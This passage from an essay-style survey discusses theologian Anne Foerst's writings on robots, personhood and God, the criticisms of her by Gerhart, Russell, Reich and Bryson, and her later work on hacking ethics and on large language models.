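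They also pointed out that Foerst had described God after all. Following Bayer, she had written that God does not exist for humans apart from the promise because God does not want to. They asked how she could know what God wants, and what it means to say that God is related to all creatures if God exists only where humans affirm the promise. Foerst answered the first question with Tillich's "theological circle", in which believers begin from God's answer and ask about their own existence in its light. She was therefore speaking from within a commitment and claimed no neutral knowledge of God. She did not answer the second question, which is a serious one for her because she had also argued that animals have dignity through their relation to God, and animals cannot trust a promise.

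Foerst had written that Cog aroused strong fear and anxiety. Gerhart and Russell pointed out that audiences had not reacted that way to the robots in *Star Wars*, and asked whether she had collected any data. In reply, she cited Sherry Turkle's book *Life on the Screen* and her own experience with visitors and with audiences at universities and churches. *Star Wars* is a poor counterexample, since cinema audiences don't deal with the robots in person. But Foerst gave no figures, and Geraci was still making the same complaint about evidence in 2007.

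The theologian Rudolf Otto described the human experience of God as fear mixed with fascination. Gerhart and Russell objected that, even if Foerst was right about the fear, she had attributed that experience to people who meet a robot and left believers with a placid promise that they need only trust. They called the result "a bleached theology and a romanticized robotology". Foerst did not respond to this objection, which may be their best, because her account of God's promise includes little about how believers experience it.

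Foerst did not really answer Gerhart and Russell's objection about language either. They use "analogy" for explaining something unknown by comparing it to something known, and "metaphor" for the rarer act of declaring two known things to be the same, as when Newton gave the heavens and the earth the same laws. By that standard, Foerst's metaphors were analogies. She replied only that people use "symbols, analogies, and metaphors" to describe reality, and admitted that her suggestions for the symbolic approach were superficial. She also did not address their question of whether it would be acceptable to "trash" Cog once the researchers had finished with it.

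### Reich's questions

K. Helmut Reich, a researcher at the University of Fribourg's School of Education, was friendlier in *Cog and God* (1998). He agreed with much of Foerst's article but wanted it to be more exact. Foerst had said that symbols have a "transcendent" meaning. Reich asked whether she meant things beyond a person's reach in everyday space and time, things nobody can experience directly, such as another person's consciousness, or something outside ordinary reality altogether. Foerst replied that people who commit themselves to a set of symbols join a community, and that this opens up levels of reality otherwise closed to them. An atheist could accept most of this reply, and it does not make clear which of the three meanings she intended.

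Reich also asked which psychological theory Cog was based on. He guessed that it was connectionism, in which a simple "brain" with a few instincts learns nearly everything else from experience. But developmental psychologists had found that close relationships can transform people or block their development, through love, insecure attachment or abuse. Reich asked whether Cog could have such relationships and whether it could develop religiously. He thought that if the design ruled out faith, theologians should know before they began a dialogue with the builders. Foerst only repeated that Cog was meant to develop as a child does, and did not name a theory or discuss attachment or faith.

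Reich himself suggested bringing the image of God closer to evolution. He read the story of Adam and Eve as showing a God who experiments and learns, and Genesis 1 as giving the earth and waters some independence. Scientists might find it easier to see the "triangle" in that version. He also saw common ground in the body, which matters both to embodied AI and to Christians, who believe that God became human in Christ. Foerst did not take up the experimenting God. Her rule about shared assumptions gives a reason to doubt the idea, since Cog's builders did not believe in that God either.

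Reich's last doubt was about the word "Cartesian". Reich argued that philosophers of science had moved on since Descartes, and that Kant had already distinguished things as they appear to people from things in themselves. Reich also expected many people to keep insisting on some kind of reality, if only to explain why science-based technology works. Foerst conceded that her picture of the Cartesian approach was simplistic. She said she believed in a reality independent of humans, but not in any objective and universally acceptable description of it. In her view, people adopt the description that best fits their experience and character, and whose stories move them most.

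That brings her closer to Kant, but it leaves the question about technology open. Whether Cog's arm reached its target did not depend on how moving anyone found the theory behind it. In 1996, Foerst included accurate prediction among Kuhn's reasons for changing a paradigm, but her 1998 account of how people choose between descriptions does not include it.

### "Robots and Theology" (2009) and other articles

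Foerst also wrote for wider audiences in these years. The German computer magazine *c't* printed her article on the "digital baby" in December 1995, and "Why Theologians Build Androids" appeared in *Insights*, the magazine of the Chicago Center for Religion and Science, in August 1997. Barreto also lists her entries on cyborgs, robotics and virtual reality in the *Encyclopedia of Science and Religion*.

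In 2009 the German journal *Erwägen Wissen Ethik* published Foerst's "Robots and Theology" with commentaries by other scholars. Matthias (2009), in *Robots, theology and the personhood of nonhumans*, objected that she had misunderstood the metaphysical basis and goals of AI and considered only a small part of its technology. The same objection applies to the 1996 article, where isomorphism matters only to researchers who want to learn about humans, not to engineers who want a useful tool.

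The computer scientist Joanna Bryson responded to the division of labour that Foerst had proposed in 1996. By 2009 Foerst was arguing that science describes and theology provides meaning, and that scientists who try to construct meaning have entered religious territory. In *Building Persons is a Choice*, Bryson (2009) left open whether science can provide meaning but insisted that it should explain why people need it. In her view, meaning motivates people to act, and evolution can account for that. The two positions are compatible, since science could explain why people look for meaning without providing it.

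Foerst and Bryson disagreed more sharply about robots. Foerst had diagnosed AI researchers as estranged in 1996, but she now treated estrangement as a sign of personhood. According to Bryson, Foerst saw "no reason to deny" the rights of a person to a robot that was demonstrably estranged. Bryson thought the knowledge involved was trivial to program, because a computer program can read all of its own memory. She thought making a machine feel anguish about its limits would be much harder, and she doubted that anyone had a good reason to try.

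Bryson added that competition for resources always gives people a reason to deny personhood. She argued that because people decide what robots are like, they can choose to build robots to which no one has obligations. She recommended mass-produced bodies and continuous backups of the robot's "brain", so that no one would hesitate to save a human rather than a robot from a fire. But she agreed with Foerst that people need to rethink personhood and that robotics helps them do so.

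## God in the Machine, and teaching and lectures at St. Bonaventure

### The book and its editions

Foerst (2004) drew on both her theology and her years at MIT in *God in the Machine*, a book for general readers published by Dutton in New York. It seems to be her only book on AI and theology, although colleges that invited her to lecture mentioned two others. Bates College's *Theologist to discuss artificial intelligence* (1998) lists a forthcoming MIT Press book by her, *God and Computers: Myths of Artificial Intelligence and Their Epistemological Implications*.

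MIT Press probably never published it. Foerst's later biographies mention neither it nor the Indiana University Press book announced in 2000. Both titles link AI to myth, so they may belong to one manuscript that changed publishers. Some of that manuscript may have ended up in *God in the Machine*, which she said took her "I don't know how many years" to write.

Vandenhoeck & Ruprecht of Göttingen published the German edition, *Von Robotern, Mensch und Gott*, in November 2008. Regine Kather translated it from the English, although German is Foerst's own language. It is now out of print. Dutton had advertised the English edition by calling the robots Cog and Kismet "two remarkable characters" and asking what it means to have a soul. The German publisher marketed the book to students and scholars, asking what people can learn from robots about being made in the image of God.

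Publishers Weekly, in its review of *God in the Machine*, found two main themes: the importance of having a body and the flexibility of personhood. Foerst combines passages from the Bible with 1990s robotics to discuss the body. Her discussion of personhood relies on Tillich's ideas of sin and justification and on audiences' reactions to Cog and Kismet. She also describes the hostility she met at MIT.

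### Golems and a partner species

Part of the book deals with golems, the artificial humans formed from clay in Jewish legend. Foerst told Berkeley Groks that building a golem was a form of prayer in 13th-century Jewish mysticism. She added that several leading early AI researchers came from this tradition and regarded the golem builders as their ancestors. In the legends, a golem is a helpful servant that can get out of control if its maker's intentions are impure. Humans are therefore creators whom God created, and whatever they make shares their sin and ambiguity.

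She also finds a golem in Psalm 139, which she translates as "You created me as a golem in my mother's womb". English Bibles usually translate the Hebrew word as something like "unformed substance", so the psalmist probably did not mean the clay servant of later stories. Her point depends only on the older meaning, since she wants to show that God knew and loved humans while they were still unfinished.

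Foerst thinks people build humanoid robots either to equal God or to find out how humans work by trying to rebuild them. She told Berkeley Groks she was interested only in the second group, whose failures increase people's admiration for creation. Her division leaves out people who build robots to sell them or to fight wars.

She hoped that robots would become a "partner species". She believed that humans try to talk to chimps and dolphins and search for life on other planets because they have been lonely since losing their relationship with God. She thought Frankenstein's creature became evil because its maker abandoned it before it could bond with anyone. Robots that had to learn from people, as Cog was supposed to, would avoid this because they could become intelligent only through good relationships.

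This hope depended on one way of building robots. MIT had already stopped developing Cog by the time the book came out, and the language models that later became the best-known AI learned mainly from text. Even a robot that learned like an infant could learn from people who treated it badly.

### From "human" to "person"

Foerst's argument about the status of robots changed between 1999 and 2005. In 1999 she asked Religion News Service whether it would be better to widen the criteria for being *human* to include chimps and some smart robots. Her concern was for people. She said humans often shut other humans out by calling them "just a Jew or just an African", and wider criteria would make that harder. She also asked whether the church should baptize robots that looked and acted like humans and were aware.

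She returned to baptism in a spring 2000 article for the magazine *Spirituality & Health*. To decide when to baptize a robot, she had to decide what separates humans from other animals, and her answer was *homo narrans*, the storytelling human. People make up stories to order what they perceive, and rarely notice their own culture's stories because they live inside them. She told Berkeley Groks that this happens at every level, from neurons that recognise patterns to societies that explain where they came from.

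By February 2005 Foerst distinguished being human from being a person. She told Glenn that being human means "needing to participate" in telling the stories that make sense of the world, while being a person requires only a role in those stories, even a passive one. Babies, people with Alzheimer's disease and humanoid robots do not tell their own stories, but other people include them in theirs because they matter in those people's lives. On this view, robots can be persons even though they cannot be human.

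Her new version no longer made chimps and robots human. However, if humans are those who tell stories, a newborn is a person but not yet a human. The word "needing" may solve this problem, because a baby needs to join in the storytelling to grow up, and Kismet had no such need. Foerst did not tell Glenn whether she meant that.

Foerst's moral purpose stayed the same. She told Glenn that people use "narratives of exclusivity", based on skin colour, religion or language, to decide who counts as a person, and she hoped that thinking about robots would help them tell more inclusive stories. But people who persecute a minority usually have an idea of a person broad enough to include that minority, and refuse to apply it. A test that depends on a community's stories also leaves the decision to the community that did the excluding. The 2005 wording helps a little, since even a hated minority has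 a role in the majority's stories, if only as the villain, but having a role does not mean the majority will treat them well.

Foerst also told Berkeley Groks that doctors should think of the body as a mechanism, but that anyone fighting genocide has to assume humans are more than machines, or there would be no reason to protect them. That claim fits badly with the preceding argument, because if a machine can be a person, being a machine is no reason to deny anyone protection.

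### Bonding as the test

Foerst replaced stories with bonding in *The ethics of AI and robotics*, an essay for the World Association for Christian Communication. The essay is undated, but it links to news from May 2022 and does not mention ChatGPT, so she probably wrote it later that year.

Foerst rejects the view that only beings that can handle symbols are persons, because it excludes infants and people in a coma but includes well-trained chimps. She starts instead from the belief that God created humans as "divine statues", each to be valued as such. She infers that people assign personhood to individuals according to how they interact with them. In her view, an AI becomes a person when it has bonded with a human, and other people should respect that bond.

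Foerst supports this with two experiments from the early 2000s, without naming the researchers. In one, teachers and computer specialists tried a deliberately bad teaching program. They gave it good marks when they entered their opinions on the computer that ran it, lower marks when they used a computer in another room, and very bad marks when a human asked them with pen and paper. They all denied that they would ever be polite to a computer.

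In the other experiment, people with green or blue armbands played games alongside computers with green or blue screens, and each group did better with machines of its own colour. After about half an hour, participants felt more solidarity with those machines than with people wearing the other colour.

Both results suggest that people apply social habits to machines without meaning to. They do not show that anyone regarded a computer as a person, and the participants in the first experiment rejected the idea. The armband result could worry Foerst, since people formed a new group and turned against other humans within half an hour.

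### Four test cases

A newborn easily passes the essay's test of personhood if its parents have named it and are telling stories about it. An abandoned newborn fails because nobody has bonded with it, though the nurses who look after it may give it a role in their stories. Foerst can answer that God made the child a person, but then its personhood does not depend on any human bond, and the bonding test is unnecessary. Readers who do not believe in God need some other reason to protect the child.

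Kismet passes both tests, because visitors enjoyed making it happy and Foerst told stories about it for years. A Counterbalance video clip of her is even titled *Anne Foerst on Kizmet as a Person*. But Foerst asks for very little on the robot's behalf. She told Glenn that "perhaps we ought to think about treating robots right", and in the essay she calls the rights of machines "questionable" as long as people can switch them off, copy them and modify them. Kismet is then a person whom its builders may switch off, so "person" means much less here than it does when people use it of a newborn.

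A doll has a name and a large part in a child's stories, so it counts as a person under the 2005 wording. Foerst could exclude it by requiring interaction, since she writes that people accept into their group anything with which they can "sufficiently interact". But interacting is an ability, and she rejected tests of ability because they exclude people in a coma. Requiring interaction could therefore exclude those people as well as the doll.

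A chatbot has no body, but it meets the test of bonding whenever someone becomes attached to it. Foerst wrote that she often wanted to thank Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and had "clearly bonded" with it, but would still accept a better model. She thought other people bond with one particular piece of hardware and make it a person. Users of an online chatbot have no such object. Thousands may be talking to copies of the same model, and it is unclear which "individual AI" any of them has bonded with.

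Foerst could exclude chatbots by requiring a body, since she told Berkeley Groks that people form communities through their bodies in a shared physical world. Herzfeld makes a similar argument in *The Artifice of Intelligence*. Like Foerst, she understands the image of God as a relationship, but she follows the theologian Karl Barth, for whom a real encounter includes looking the other in the eye. Foerst's test of bonding has no such requirement.

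### Reviews and criticism

The reviewer for *Science and Theology News*, in *God in the Machine* (2006), thought the golem section was the best part of the book but complained that Foerst never defined "bonding". He also raised the doll objection, using his car as an example. He had loved his 1976 El Camino, but nobody accused him of murder when he entered it in a demolition derby. He also mentioned Weizenbaum's secretary, who asked Weizenbaum to leave the room while she confided in ELIZA. He argued that people humanise whatever they bond with, so they cannot use a bond to determine what is a person. His objection is sound, and it is more pressing for Foerst's later essay, which relies even more on bonding.

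Publishers Weekly also found the personhood theme "less persuasive" than the theme of the body, wanted more concrete description of the technology, and complained about academic jargon. Harvey Cox, whose praise Dutton printed with Foerst's book, called the style straightforward, but he had known Foerst since she introduced him to Cog.

Geraci thought science fiction supported Foerst's claim that people both fear intelligent machines and feel drawn to them. In *Terminator 2*, for example, the hero runs from the machine that has come to save him. Geraci compared this mixture of fear and attraction to Rudolf Otto's description of how people experience God. From this he concluded that people have raised machines to divine status, and that this threatens Christian theology and upsets Foerst's order of God, humans and machines. Science fiction films are better evidence of what audiences like to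 imagine than of what visitors felt when they met Cog.

The US military was funding research on ethical robots, and Bryson feared that someone might next declare the robots legally responsible for their actions, which would let the people who built and used them escape responsibility. Bryson also objected that if minds depend on bodies, as Foerst's belief in embodiment implies, a robot's mind must be very different from a human one.

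The longest study of Foerst is *Anne Foerst dimensión religiosa de la búsqueda de inteligencia artificial* (2016), a 351-page doctoral thesis by Francisco José Génova Omedes, published by the theological faculty in Barcelona. Génova Omedes, a Spanish priest who trained as an engineer and teaches electronics, came across her work during his master's studies. He followed the thesis with *Anne Foerst* (2017), a 26-page article in the journal *Salmanticensis*. He argues that robotics goes back to the origins of humankind and that technology is central to being human.

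Génova also told Foerst that her idea of personhood was too vague. According to *Book Explores AI, Theology*, she welcomed the criticism and said there was "nothing better" for a researcher than to be challenged. She did not say how she would make the idea more exact. The later essay names a condition, bonding, but does not define it.

### Hacking ethics

Much of Foerst's later work has been on computer security. St. Bonaventure University lists ethical hacking and cybersecurity ethics among her research interests, along with religious and ethical questions about AI and robotics. She wrote a textbook for her course CYB 201, Cybersecurity Ethics. The book bases its ethics on a secular reading of the Ten Commandments, according to St. Bonaventure University's *Foerst to publish new book on cybersecurity and hacking ethics* (2022).

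*Cybersecurity and Hacking Ethics* (Foerst, 2022) starts with ancient ethical codes, then covers hackers' tricks and culture, privacy, internet-connected devices, information and identity theft, and online falsehoods. Students discuss questions in small groups, report to the class and then look for examples in the *New York Times*. The last chapter, "Ethical Project Management for Nerds", is about keeping potential hackers from turning against their employers; the university describes insiders as the most common hacking threat.

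Foerst wrote more sympathetically about hackers in a magazine article for the same readers who had already read about *homo narrans*. In *Hacker Spirituality*, Foerst (2023) argues that hackers have formed "a kind of religion", with the computer as its symbol and hacking as its ritual. Its sacred text is the "Hacker's Manifesto", which a hacker called The Mentor wrote in 1986 after other hackers were arrested. He praised the computer as a teacher that does what he tells it and never dislikes him. Hackers tell stories about the brilliant underdog and about free information, and they distinguish sharply between insiders and outsiders.

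By this standard, many enthusiastic hobbies would count as religions. But the comparison helps explain why a hacker may care more about getting in than about what he finds. Foerst describes a gradual move into crime, in which someone breaks in for fun, leaves the owner a warning, and on another occasion looks for something to sell. In one example, she wrongly calls Elon Musk a college dropout. He has a bachelor's degree from the University of Pennsylvania.

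### The 2024 lectures on language models

Foerst gave two lectures in 2024 on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In April she spoke in Chicago to Presbyterian and Lutheran church representatives. St. Bonaventure University announced the talk as a keynote on 20 April at the Presbyterian church's "annual synod", but Barreto dates it to 19 April and calls the event the Ecumenical Roundtable on Faith, Science and Technology. Barreto's account, written after the meeting, is more likely to be right.

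Foerst began with her students, who had tried to make ChatGPT produce something racist and got frustrated when it took longer than they expected. She said that language models work with numbers, not language, that nobody knows how they form their ideas, and that tuning them is "more of an art than a science". Because they learn from human writing, they reproduce its racism and sexism. She also warned about copyright, the loss of white-collar jobs and the "illusion of privacy", since companies store what users type.

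In Barreto's report, Foerst also said ChatGPT remembers everything anyone tells it. That is misleading, because the model does not learn from each conversation as it happens, although a company can store conversations and use them to train later models.

Foerst told the churches that they had the moral authority to speak about these dangers but that nobody was hearing them. According to Barreto, she worried most that people might come to depend on chatbots and shut out other humans. In the 2022 essay she had worried that obedient machines might lead people to expect obedience from each other.

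She also said that language models have no bodies, do not reflect on themselves and will not achieve human consciousness. In a heading, Barreto called them "an 'it' not a 'who'". By the essay's reasoning, however, a user who has bonded with a chatbot has made it a person. Foerst cannot exclude chatbots for lacking self-reflection, since Kismet lacked it too, so the main difference between Kismet and chatbots is that chatbots have no bodies.

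In November 2024 she gave a similar lecture, "Large Language Models: Theological Implications", to about 100 people at Butler University in Indianapolis. Its topics included the ethics of the models and their challenge to human self-understanding, according to St. Bonaventure's *Foerst gives lecture, meets with students at Butler University* (2024). Butler had invited Ankur Gupta, a computer scientist working on "artificial wisdom", to respond. This is the latest lecture of hers that either university records. Copies of the news item on St. Bonaventure's website are dated June 2026, but they describe the 2024 lecture.

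### Does intelligence still need a body?

Models without bodies have since done mathematics that few humans could. In 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored at the gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and by late 2026 such models were proving major theorems.

Foerst had answered such results long before they came. She told Berkeley Groks in 2004 that intelligence evolved to help humans survive everywhere, and that chess and mathematics were "more or less a by-product". In the 2022 essay she added that chess is hard for people and easy for machines, while buttering bread is the reverse. So she was not changing the test after a machine had passed it, which she accused others of doing after Deep Blue. But if a machine can play chess and do mathematics without a body, then not every kind of intelligence requires one, and mathematics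 is a large part of what most people mean by intelligence.

Machines that can converse challenge Foerst's view of intelligence more directly than any theorem does, because she thought social interaction was central to it. In 2004 she said that "real interactive technology" would have to be embodied and social. But by 2022 she accepted that GPT-3, a language model without a body, could hold philosophical discussions and would "clearly pass" the Turing test, in which a machine tries to converse like a human.

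Foerst could reply that language models get their intelligence from the people with bodies who wrote the text. Her remark that the models mirror human prejudice suggests this reply. But it would reduce her claim to a much weaker one, that an intelligent system needs somebody's body somewhere in its history. That would be hard to test, since all the text available for training comes directly or indirectly from humans.

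That leaves physical skill. In 2022 Foerst cited the fact that driverless cars were "still not fully functional" as evidence of how much human intelligence depends on the body. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, which weakens her example but not her principle, because a car has sensors and moves through the world.

A better test would be to give an unfamiliar body to a model that learned mostly from text. If, with little practice, the model could cook, clean and butter bread in a real kitchen as well as a person, that would count heavily against Foerst's claim. It would support her claim if a robot grew up among people, as Cog was meant to, and came to understand things that models trained on text could not.
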